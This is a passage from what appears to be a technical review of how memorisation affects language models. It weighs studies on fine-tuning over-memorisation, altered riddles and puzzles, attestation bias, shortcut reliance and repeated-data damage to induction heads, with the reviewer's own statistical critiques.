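| MAWPS | 89.7 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| TabMWP | 67.1 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| Minerva | 27.4 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 17.9 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
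| Average of the last six | 60.2 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 60.9 |

The merged model is an average of the two versions. Ruan and colleagues took the changes that training had made to the original weights by epoch 3 and by epoch 10, and added half of each to the original model:

merged weights = original weights + ½ × (changes by epoch 3 + changes by epoch 10)

The reweighted model did better than the epoch 10 model on every benchmark in the table. It was trained in a separate run that multiplied each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave to the correct token. This reduces how much training raises the model's confidence in tokens it has already learned.

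The epoch 10 model was also less well calibrated. Ruan and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95 per cent confidence, of which 75 per cent are right, and 40 with 70 per cent confidence, of which 70 per cent are right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The fine-tuned model's error rose from 0.145 at epoch 3 to 0.204 at epoch 10, and by then most of its answers had a confidence above 0.9.

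Its answers also became more alike, with diversity falling from 47.7 to 37.7 on a score that counts distinct word sequences. This matters because developers often have a model attempt a problem several times and pick the best attempt. With three or more attempts, the epoch 3 model overtook the epoch 10 model, and making the later model sample more randomly did not close the gap.

### Why repetition suppresses alternatives

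Ruan and colleagues explain over-memorisation by the standard training loss. The model's next-token probabilities come from a score for each token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is

gradient = probability of the token − 1, if the token is the correct one

gradient = probability of the token, for every other token

Training moves each token's score against its gradient, so it raises the score of the token in the training solution and lowers the scores of all other tokens, including those that would have started an equally good solution.

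Suppose a solution could open with "First" or "We". The model gives "First" a probability of 0.5, "We" 0.3 and everything else together 0.2, and the training solution begins with "First". If one update changes the scores by exactly the size of the gradient, "First" rises to about 0.68 and "We" falls to about 0.18. Real updates change the scores only indirectly, through the weights, but ten passes over the same solution push in the same direction each time. By Ruan and colleagues' own formula, the suppression is proportional to a token's probability, so the most plausible alternatives are suppressed most, although they describe the suppression as uniform.

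This explains the high perplexity, low diversity and excess confidence well, but it also means that the three are nearly the same finding. Ruan and colleagues identify over-memorisation by the low probability that a model assigns to unseen correct solutions. A model that has shifted probability away from alternatives will nearly always produce more uniform answers with higher confidence, so its diversity and calibration scores provide little independent evidence that memorisation has side effects.

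Another problem with the calibration result is that Ruan and colleagues define confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the generated solution. A solution can consist mostly of easily predicted tokens, such as numbers copied from the question and stock phrases, and still end in a wrong answer. The higher score therefore shows that the model assigned more probability to its wording, which is not quite the same as assigning more probability to its answer being correct.

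Accuracy with preambles and on other benchmarks does not follow from the definition in this way. The gradient account explains the preamble result only if an unfamiliar opening puts the model on a path that training has suppressed, where it makes more mistakes. That's plausible, since the preambles resemble the start of a solution, but Ruan and colleagues did not test it directly. Their preambles also leave the problem unchanged, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be with paraphrased questions or different numbers.

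A simpler possibility is that the model had only learned the style that all MetaMathQA solutions share, which would be general learning, not memorisation. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because at high learning rates perplexity also rose on unseen MetaMathQA questions, where the shared style should have helped. It rose more on GSM8K, though, so style may account for some of the increase.

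### How firm are the differences?

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy of about 75 per cent, the standard error of one score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,319), or 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.7 points. The two versions differ by the same amount when preambles are added, and a gap of one standard error can easily arise by chance.

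Both versions answered the same problems, however, which makes the comparison more precise. Ruan and colleagues don't report how often only one version was right. If that happened on 15 per cent of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, and the gap would be 1.6 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of about 2. The later version did worse with all four preambles, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, but the four tests used the same problems, so they aren't independent. The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, and Ruan and colleagues report only one run.

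The out-of-distribution average depends heavily on one benchmark. MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, accounts for 5.9 of the 12.1 points lost across the six benchmarks. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, but the earlier model scored 17.9 and the later one 12.0. A model usually scores below chance when it fails to give its answers in the form the scoring program expects. The drop may therefore mean that the later model was worse at following an unfamiliar answer format, which would still be a kind of brittleness but not a loss of mathematical ability. Without MMLU-STEM, the average fall is about 1.2 points, most of it on ASDiv and TabMWP, which asks questions about tables. The later model did better on Minerva.

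The two versions also differed in more than memorisation. The epoch 10 model had trained for more than three times as long. The learning rate fell steadily during training, so the epoch 3 model, taken from the middle of a run, differs from a model whose training was planned to end at epoch 3.

The reweighted model also trained for ten epochs. It matched the ordinary epoch 10 model on GSM8K, had less than half its perplexity, and scored 60.9 per cent out of distribution against 58.1, so long training alone doesn't explain the loss. But MMLU-STEM again accounts for more than half of the difference, and reweighting weakens the training signal as well as the pressure to memorise. The success of merging is harder to interpret because Ruan and colleagues do not report whether the merged model had memorised less.

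Another experiment by Ruan and colleagues counts against memorisation as the cause. They tested different rules for choosing when to stop training, using LoRA and a variant called PiSSA. With PiSSA, out-of-distribution accuracy was 68.0 per cent at epoch 1, 65.5 at epoch 2 and 65.5 at epoch 10. Perplexity on held-out MetaMathQA questions was lowest at epoch 2. All of the loss in accuracy therefore came before perplexity began to rise, and over-memorisation added nothing to it. With LoRA, however, most of the loss came later, as accuracy fell from 71.3 to 70.6 and then to 67.9 per cent at epoch 9. (These averages are higher than those in the table, although Ruan and colleagues describe the test sets as the same.) Specialising in one kind of mathematics problem may be enough to weaken a model on others, even before it starts to over-memorise.

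### Memory Dial

In Memory Dial, Zhang and Emami varied only the memorisation pressure, so training length cannot explain the differences between their models. They set the pressure with a loss that has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

The standard loss is the sum of −ln p over the training tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The sharpened loss is the same, except that the model's scores are first divided by τ. Zhang and Emami set τ to 0.1, which makes every difference between scores ten times larger. At α = 0, training uses only the standard loss, and increasing α gives the sharpened loss a larger share of the weight.

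Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one scores one point lower than the other. The standard loss is 1.31 and the sharpened loss is 10.0, and the sharpened loss pushes the correct token's score up about 14 times as hard. If the correct token instead scores one point higher, the standard loss pushes with a strength of 0.27 and the sharpened loss with almost none, at 0.0005. Zhang and Emami describe the sharpened loss as favouring tokens the model is already fairly confident in. In this two-token case, though, it pushes harder than the standard loss only until the correct token's probability reaches about 58 per cent. It trains the model to rank the correct token first, but does little to raise that token's probability further.

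They trained models of six sizes and tested them on five multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark they repeatedly mixed 50 questions and their answers into the training text and held back another 950. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on the seen questions by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Accuracy on the unseen questions never changed by more than 0.7 points. The standard error of a score on 950 questions is about 1.6 points, so changes this small are no sign that memorising the seen questions made the models worse at the others.

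Zhang and Emami's finding that calibration did not get worse comes from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Expected calibration error was 0.087 at α = 0, 0.082 at α = 0.3 and 0.079 at α = 0.6. They do not report the error at α = 1.

Zhang and Emami also tested robustness directly, on SWAG, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a sentence from four options. Perturbing the input lowered accuracy from 29.5 to 29.2 per cent at α = 0, and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent at α = 1. The larger fall at α = 1 is in the direction that Ruan and colleagues would expect, but Zhang and Emami rightly call the result inconclusive. There was no steady trend at the values of α in between, and all the scores were close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give, so the models had little ability for a perturbation to disrupt.

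Some of the results Zhang and Emami report are inconsistent. At α = 1 the standard loss drops out, leaving only the sharpened loss. They also trained GPT-2 Small separately with that loss, and on ARC-Easy it scored 67.4 per cent on seen questions and 62.0 on unseen ones. Yet they report 73.2 and 64.8 per cent at α = 0.6, and say that seen accuracy keeps rising with α. These can't all be right if the other settings were the same. They also give the unseen accuracy of GPT-2 Small on ARC-Easy at α = 0 as 45.8 per cent in one place and 63.2 in another. Finally, they treat a shrinking gap between unseen and seen perplexity as a sign of more memorisation, but memorising the seen text should widen the gap.

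Zhang and Emami also report model sizes that don't match the models they name. They list models of 250 million, 13 billion and 27 billion parameters from OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. OPT comes in nine sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but none has 250 million or 27 billion. The figure of 27 billion may be a slip for 2.7 billion, which is a released size. Their hardware makes this likelier, because they used at most two processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 27 billion parameters, its gradients and the two running averages that the optimiser keeps would take up at least 216 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If the sizes are wrong, their finding that larger models respond more strongly to α covers a much narrower range of sizes than it appears to.

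These problems are a good reason not to rely much on the main result until someone repeats the experiment, though they don't show that the result is false.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and Emami's unseen questions came from the same benchmarks as the seen ones, and Ruan and colleagues found no loss on familiar kinds of question either. Their losses appeared with preambles and on other benchmarks. Zhang and Emami did not compare accuracy across benchmarks, and performance in their one robustness test was near chance. Both studies also found that outputs become more alike. When Zhang and Emami sampled ten continuations for each of eight prompts, the average token overlap between two continuations rose from 0.37 at α = 0 to 0.53 at α = 1. Some of this increase was an improvement, since one prompt asked for the capital of France and correct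 answers to it should agree.

The only real conflict between the two studies is over calibration, and their different loss functions could explain it. The standard loss rewards extra confidence however sure the model already is, so training with it for ten epochs can make a model very overconfident. The sharpened loss in Memory Dial stops rewarding extra confidence once the right token has a clear lead, so a model can learn to answer the seen questions correctly without becoming much more confident in general. If this is right, the overconfidence that Ruan and colleagues found comes from prolonged training with the standard loss, and memorisation doesn't necessarily cause it. The two studies also measured confidence on different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact.

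Ruan and colleagues trained their model much more than Zhang and Emami did. Their model processed a million worked solutions, in ten epochs over 100,000 examples. Zhang and Emami trained for 449 steps of 16 examples, or about 7,200 examples, and half of these were ordinary text that would have helped preserve the model's general behaviour. When they extended one experiment to 2,000 steps, accuracy on unseen questions remained stable, but even 2,000 steps is a small fraction of Ruan and colleagues' training.

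The tasks differed as well. A mathematics problem has many valid solutions, and a model that has suppressed all but one may have no alternative when something disturbs it. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to prefer the right option to the wrong ones. If suppressed alternatives cause brittleness, the damage should appear mainly in longer free-form answers, where Zhang and Emami did not test robustness. On present evidence, heavy fine-tuning probably reduces robustness on unfamiliar material, though perhaps by only a point or two, and it isn't clear how much of that loss is due to memorisation.

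### Fragile recitation and fragile abilities

Some researchers report that a model stops reciting a memorised passage after a small change to the prompt. This fragility is separate from whether the model gets worse at solving problems.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, tested about 10,000 passages on Pythia models of eight sizes. They gave each model 32 tokens of a passage, sometimes after inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the real continuation it produced. They counted passages scoring above 0.5 as memorised. Changing the prompt lowered the scores of memorised passages by 0.6 and those of the others by 0.01.

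This contrast largely reflects the starting scores. A memorised passage that scores 0.9 can lose 0.6, but an unmemorised one that scores 0.05 can lose at most 0.05, however badly the change disrupts the model. The smaller loss therefore does not show that the model is more robust on text it has not memorised. A lower score also does not necessarily mean a worse answer. If someone shuffles the opening of a passage, the original continuation may no longer be the best one, and a model that abandons it may be responding sensibly to the shuffled text.

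Zhang and colleagues' explanation is also hard to assess. They report that about 79 per cent of memorised passages have low redundancy, meaning that few of their tokens are predictable from the rest, and that these passages are about twice as fragile as those with high redundancy. But they then conclude the opposite, that more redundant text is both easier to memorise and more fragile. Their printed formula does not settle which claim they intended, because its sign makes redundancy increase as the tokens become more varied.

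Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, disturbed the model rather than the prompt. They studied 20 models from six families, including Pythia, OLMo and the code model StarCoder. At each token, a language model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and every layer adds to it. They added random noise to this list at the first layer, with a strength of 10 to 50 per cent of the numbers' typical size, and compared the activity of later layers with that of the undisturbed model.

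The noise disrupted the early layers most. In later layers the activity generally moved back towards normal, but it recovered less on memorised passages than on others. Chen and colleagues infer that recitation depends on more sensitive pathways. This comparison avoids the problem of the low starting scores, because it measures similarity to the model's own normal activity. But it doesn't control for the type of text. About three-quarters of the passages that Pythia had memorised were highly structured material such as code, which may be more sensitive to noise whether or not the model has memorised it.

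Even if recitation depends on sensitive pathways, the model's other abilities may not. The noise experiment suggests they do not, since the same models recovered better on text they had not memorised. Recitation also need not become more fragile as models improve. Chen and colleagues found that, within the OLMo family, more capable models continued to recite more reliably under noise.

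## When does a memorised answer override the input?

Changing a few words in a prompt often stops a model from reciting a memorised passage, but sometimes the model still gives a stored answer even though the change makes it wrong. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in an accident, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, reports that models still answer "the mother" in versions where the mother has died or the surgeon is explicitly a man.

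The paper compares this with the Moses illusion. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. They know the story, but the question is so close to a familiar one that they give the familiar answer. A model's mistake on the surgeon riddle is therefore weak evidence that it cannot reason, and it is also weak evidence of memorisation until other explanations have been ruled out.

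### How a stored continuation can win

The clearest case comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks, including Memo Trap, which has 936 prompts. One prompt is a request for a quote ending in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder".

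The instruction raises the score of "heavy", while the saying, which occurs many times in training data, raises the score of "fonder". With only these two options,

probability of "heavy" = 1 / (1 + exp(score of "fonder" − score of "heavy"))

Suppose that in a small model the saying adds 2 points to "fonder" and the instruction adds 3 points to "heavy". The probability of "heavy" is then 73 per cent. In a larger model the saying might add 7 points and the instruction 5, which lowers the probability of "heavy" to 12 per cent. The larger model responds more strongly to the instruction, but its response to the saying has grown even more. Real networks may not simply add the two influences, but the example shows how a model can get better at following instructions and still fail to follow this one.

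Most model families in the contest got steadily worse at Memo Trap as they grew. OPT and PaLM improved slightly at the largest sizes, but they too started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the task has a loophole, because a model might begin with "fonder" and still finish with "heavy", as in "fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest closing it by adding a full stop to each option, though the example they print already has these full stops.

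Two other winning tasks show that the same conflict can arise without a memorised passage, when the input contradicts shared knowledge such as the spelling of a word or the usual value of π. In Resisting Correction, models had to copy sentences exactly, including mistakes such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models failed more often. In Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit, and the largest model in every model family did worse than the smallest.

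Performance does not always keep falling as models get larger. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven prize tasks. When the prompt included one worked demonstration, the decline with size levelled off or reversed on all of them. A demonstration does not change the model's weights, so this result suggests that a model can keep a stored answer and still learn from the prompt when not to use it.

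*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested Memo Trap on models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with extended reasoning than without it, but its accuracy stayed about the same as the reasoning grew longer. Reasoning may help when it restates the instruction, but it also gives the model another chance to write the famous version of the phrase.

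### Altered puzzles

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a benchmark built from classic Chinese puzzles and brain-teasers. It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Each pair contains an original problem and a version in which annotators changed a few words so that it needed a completely different solution.

In one pair of problems, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after 300 ÷ 130, or about 2.3 hours. The altered version keeps the same numbers but has the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. A model that still divides 300 by 130 has used the standard method for the familiar problem.

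Average accuracy across all the models fell from about 73 per cent on the original text problems to 21 per cent on the altered versions. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1 to 29.9 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.5 to 22.7 per cent, so models trained to reason at length had no clear advantage. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

One benign explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the models treated the changed words as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to intend. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a notice saying that the problem was correct and should be read literally. Accuracy on the altered problems rose by only about 5 points and remained 46.9 points below the original scores. When both versions included the notice, the gap was still about 44 points. Some models may have ignored the notice, but treating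 the changes as typing errors probably explains only a small part of the fall.

Models may also expect every problem to have a solution, but this would explain only some of o1's errors. It got only 13.75 per cent of the 32 altered text problems with no solution right, but its accuracy on the other 126 was still only about 34 per cent.

The benchmark doesn't rule out that the altered problems are harder. The annotators chose originals that models could already solve, so the original scores are high by design, but they did not choose the altered versions this way. Yan and colleagues also did not measure whether the models had memorised the originals. A model could have learned a general method from thousands of problems about approaching vehicles and misapplied it to the altered version, without memorising any particular puzzle.

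*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) comes closer to isolating memorisation. It pairs genuine riddles with look-alikes that have plain, literal answers. Nine models averaged 84.9 per cent on the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on the look-alikes, so the failure persists in tests from 2026. The study also measured how closely each model could recall each riddle's text. Greater recall of a riddle was associated with 1.43 times the odds of solving it and 0.76 times the odds of solving its look-alike. Multiplying the odds by 0.76 would lower an accuracy of 50.7 per cent to about 44 per cent.

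These opposite effects are hard to explain by difficulty alone, because an easy topic should raise accuracy on both versions. They also suggest that the models did more than treat everything that sounded like a riddle as a trick question, since that habit would not depend on which riddles they had memorised. However, the study did not control the models' training data. The riddles that models recall well are probably also the most famous, and people discuss those at length, so a model may have learned their solutions from explanations as well as from the riddles' own wording.

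*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found no clear evidence that models favour a stored solution when the input allows others. It removed clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions fitted, including the original one. Models that favoured a stored solution should have given the original more often than a forecast based on simple ways of searching for a solution. For three open models, the differences from this forecast were +0.51, −0.05 and +0.60 percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals extending 5 or 6 points either way. Nobody knows whether these models had trained on the puzzles, so they may have had no stored solution to favour.

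### Altered pictures

Models that take images as well as text make similar mistakes when someone alters a familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to count things in altered pictures, such as the legs on a five-legged dog or the stripes in a four-striped Adidas logo. All five had correctly answered every question about the unaltered pictures.

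| What the models had to judge | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Legs of an animal with one extra | 2.1 |
| Features of an altered car or shoe logo | 6.1 |
| Stars or stripes on an altered flag | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces, with one removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Rows or columns of an altered game board | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9 |
| Contents of the odd cell in an invented grid | 22.4 |
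| Average of the seven tasks | 17.1 |

About 76 per cent of the answers matched the familiar version, such as four legs for the dog. The overall accuracy is slightly inflated because the optical illusion score includes unaltered illusions. The models scored 23.7 per cent on the altered illusions alone, and using that score would reduce the overall average to about 13 per cent.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, and it got 95.3 per cent right on the leg-counting task. Poor vision alone therefore does not explain the models' errors, because the information about the extra leg was available and the models failed to use it. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that recognising the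 subject contributes to the error.

Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1 per cent and reduced the share of familiar answers to 35.1 per cent. Familiar answers fell by nearly twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the new answers were also wrong. Models trained to count did better on the benchmark, with 36 per cent. Both results suggest that weak counting contributes to the failures, since a model that counts badly may be more likely to give a memorised answer.

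The invented grids are the most useful comparison because no model could have memorised them. Each grid followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and the models had to report what that cell contained. They were right only 22.4 per cent of the time, and over half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. Models can therefore overlook an anomaly just because the rest of the picture makes it unlikely. But they did much worse on the animals and game boards, which is consistent with familiarity adding to the effect, although those tasks may also be visually harder.

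Even where familiarity matters, most of these tests concern general knowledge, such as the number of legs on a dog. The results are good evidence that what a model has learned can override its visual input, but not good evidence about memorisation of particular examples. Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in the summer of 2025.

The image problems in RoR-Bench also suggest that recognising a familiar problem can lead a model to the wrong answer. GPT-4.5-Preview scored 91.2 per cent on the originals and 17.9 per cent on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63.2 and 38.2 per cent. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that OpenAI's models more often identified the famous visual effect behind a picture, which helped them on the originals but hurt them on the altered versions.

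### Attestation bias

A memorised statement can also distort a model's judgement of what a text implies. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A model that has memorised the hypothesis as a fact may answer "yes" in both cases. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias.

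Researchers tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B could judge if a premise entails a hypothesis. To decide whether a hypothesis was attested, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise rarely entailed the hypothesis, and counted how often the models still claimed that it did. The models were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely, respectively, to make this mistake when they considered the hypothesis true. A manual check found that 9.6 per cent of the altered premises did entail the hypothesis, so some of these answers were correct.

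McKenna and colleagues also changed the names but kept the logic, for example replacing India and rice with another place and food. The correct answers stayed the same, but the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3 per cent with the original names to 55.3 per cent with common new names, 66.5 per cent with rare ones and 75.7 per cent with placeholders such as "location X". They conclude that models use names to look up stored statements, and that a large amount of training text about a name can make it harder for a model to draw new inferences about it.

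McKenna and colleagues also compared questions where the bias gives the right answer with questions where it gives the wrong one. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When placeholders replaced the names, which should largely prevent the model from recalling the fact, it still scored 67.1 and 18.8. The gap shrank much more for LLaMA and PaLM. At least for GPT-3.5, the two groups must therefore differ in other ways too, so the bias does not account for the full 74-point gap.

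The word "attested" suggests that the statement was in the training data, but McKenna and colleagues did not search that data. A model may treat a statement as true because that exact sentence was in its training data, because many documents support it, or because the model inferred it from something else. Their experiments support the claim that prior belief affects inference, but do not show how much of that belief is memorised. The effect matters in practice either way. If a company's staff rulebook differs from common practice, a chatbot given the rulebook may still report common practice as the company's rule.

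*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes attestation bias to a model's pre-training, and hypothesis-only shortcuts, which are easily confused with it, to quirks of the dataset. In MNLI, a large collection of inference questions, the people who wrote the hypotheses often used words such as "not" and "never" in contradictions. A classifier given only the hypothesis picks the right one of three labels 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

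### Right answers from corrupted inputs

Models often answer inference questions correctly even after someone has removed all the nouns. If the remaining words are barely intelligible, recall of the original question seems a natural explanation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested it on eight language models. They measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

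share retained = 100 × (score after corruption − chance) ÷ (score before corruption − chance)

A model that scores 90 per cent on three-way questions and 67 per cent after corruption retains about 60 per cent of its accuracy above chance. With nouns removed, models that answered directly retained between 36 and 70 per cent on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to fool strong models.

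Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then searched for the text of the questions in the public training data of OLMo 2. They counted a premise as seen if the data contained either of two 13-word sequences sampled from the premise, or the whole premise if it was long enough. If exposure protected against corruption, models should have lost less accuracy on questions with seen premises. They made 80 comparisons across four open models, four sets of questions and five kinds of corruption. Only 7 had 95 per cent intervals that excluded zero, the differences went in both directions, and the average difference was −0.8 points. About 4 of the 80 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if exposure had no effect.

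This is good evidence that training on the source text doesn't explain why models stay accurate when the input is corrupted, but it is weaker evidence about memorised answers. ANLI premises are often Wikipedia passages, and a model trained on the passage was not necessarily trained on the question or its label. The search found too few hypotheses in the data to compare. Two of the models were also not from the OLMo family, so the search could only suggest what was in their training data, and even the OLMo models were a generation newer than the data searched.

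For a stronger test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis produced 368 new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so no model could have seen them. Some were in the style of MNLI and others lacked its best-known cues. With nouns removed from the questions, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style questions (50 to 75 per cent) than on those without the cues (37 to 57 per cent). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not", all seven models tested retained more on the questions without the cues. Shortcuts can therefore produce most of the resistance to corruption on MNLI, without any memory of the questions.

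A model can also answer correctly from general knowledge, without using the input. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, models retained 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance. The models had probably already learned the biomedical facts. This is harmless when the evidence agrees with those facts, but a doctor who asks about a new trial that contradicts them needs an answer based on the passage.

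The corruption study examines why models still answer correctly when the input has lost information, while the altered riddles test whether models answer incorrectly when the input has changed, so the findings don't contradict each other. But the study does weaken a common inference, because a model that ignores the input may be relying on a shortcut whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Controls for the rival explanations

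A model may do worse on an altered puzzle because it memorised the original or because the altered version is harder. To distinguish these causes, a researcher also needs to test both versions in unfamiliar wording. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a set of famous puzzles and 40 per cent on the altered versions. When the researcher rewrites both sets with new stories but the same logic, it scores 70 and 60 per cent. The alteration lowers the score by 50 points in the famous wording and 10 in the new wording, so about 40 points of the loss depend on familiarity. If the loss were 50 points in both wordings, the cause would be the harder logic of the altered versions.

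A researcher can test whether a model is treating a change to a familiar question as a typing error by making the change clearly deliberate. For example, a surgeon riddle could mention the mother's death twice and describe her funeral. If the model still answers "the mother", it is not correcting a typing error. Asking the model to restate the facts before it answers would also show whether it had registered the change.

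General knowledge is harder to rule out, because any text famous enough to have a memorised wording is usually also well known in other ways, so the researcher needs to control the training. She could invent a riddle and train one copy of a model on its exact text many times, a second copy on the same solution explained in many different wordings, and a third on unrelated text of the same length. She would then test all three on an altered version of the riddle. If only the first copy gave the old answer, memorised wording would be the likely cause. If the first two gave it equally often, knowledge of the solution would be enough to explain the error. If all three did, the error would have to come from something the copies already shared, such as reliance on a shortcut in the question or a tendency to treat riddles as tricks.

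## Does memorisation make a model's internals harder to interpret?

Testing a model on altered puzzles shows only its outputs, so a researcher has to infer whether a stored answer caused a mistake. Examining the model's internals could settle this, unless memorisation makes them harder to understand. It might do so by damaging mechanisms that researchers can already explain, or by adding new ones that have no short description.

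### Repeated text and induction heads

The main evidence of damage comes from a study by the AI company Anthropic, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022). It covered language models of many sizes, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Most of the tokens were unique, and the rest came from a small sample of text repeated many times. The researchers then measured each model's error on text it had not seen.

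One run repeated 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, so the repeats made up 10 per cent of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters then did about as badly on new text as a normally trained model half its size. The paper's abstract gives the equivalent size as 400 million parameters, while the main text says the loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. Leaving out a tenth of the training text would have done much less harm.

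The damage was greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition. Hernandez and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's limited capacity. If 5 per cent of the data appears twice, there is too much text to memorise and the model sees it too rarely. If 0.01 per cent appears 1,000 times, the model memorises it easily, but the memorised text takes up little capacity. Between these extremes, the model can memorise the repeated text but has to use much of its capacity to do so. The most damaging number of repeats varied with model size, which fits this explanation. With 1,220 repeats the damage was worst in models of 10 to 100 million parameters, and with 122 repeats it was worst at around a billion.

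They also give a rough calculation of why training might favour such a bad bargain. The average error per token, −ln p, is about 2.0 for a model with 800 million parameters, 2.2 for one with 400 million and zero for fully memorised text. A model that memorises the repeated tenth of its training text and does as badly on the rest as a model of half its size has an average error of

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

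This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour the exchange if the model had no cheaper way to memorise the text.

It isn't clear that memorising takes up so much capacity. The repeated sample contained about 100 million tokens, and an error of 2.0 is about 2.9 bits per token, so memorising all of it would take roughly 290 million bits. This is only 10 per cent of what the larger model can store at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The share rises to 46 per cent at the 0.78 bits per parameter reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, and that would fit the apparent halving in size much better.

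Hernandez and colleagues then studied induction heads, a mechanism that researchers understand unusually well. Language models contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head works with a second head in an earlier layer to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Potter" and the current token is "Pot", the induction head raises the probability of "ter". The same rule works for any text, including names the model has never seen, so it is a good example of a general mechanism with a short description.

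Researchers tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row and measuring the error. When repeated text made up 3 per cent of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, copying fell to the level of a model three times smaller, while general error rose to that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller. In a small model trained with 50 per cent repeated text, seeing more copies of the paragraph did not reduce the error at all.

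A model could lose the ability to copy for several reasons, so Hernandez and colleagues also measured the induction heads directly. They gave the models random tokens and then the same tokens again. In the sequence K, 7, Q, 3, K, an induction head at the second K should attend to the 7, because the 7 follows the earlier K. The prefix matching score measures how strongly heads attend to the right token. With 3 per cent repeated text, the score fell by more than general performance did, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the fall. The summary reports a 32 per cent reduction in effective model size, which is equivalent to the factor of 1.47 in a figure caption, while the main text reports a factor of 2. The extra damage to prefix matching also didn't appear at every level of repetition, and Hernandez and colleagues call this evidence less conclusive than their results on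 copying.

The clearest examples come from models with only one or two layers. At the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a normally trained one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97 per cent after "Pot", while one trained on repeated text gave it less than 4 per cent. In two-layer models, the probability of "ley" in the invented word "unDursleyish" was 68 per cent after normal training and 0.4 per cent after training on repeated text.

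Hernandez and colleagues investigated whether the induction head in a two-layer model had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that models also contain heads that suppress copying, so a model can copy badly even if its induction heads still work. Hernandez and colleagues therefore show that repetition damages copying and sometimes prefix matching, but not how it does so.

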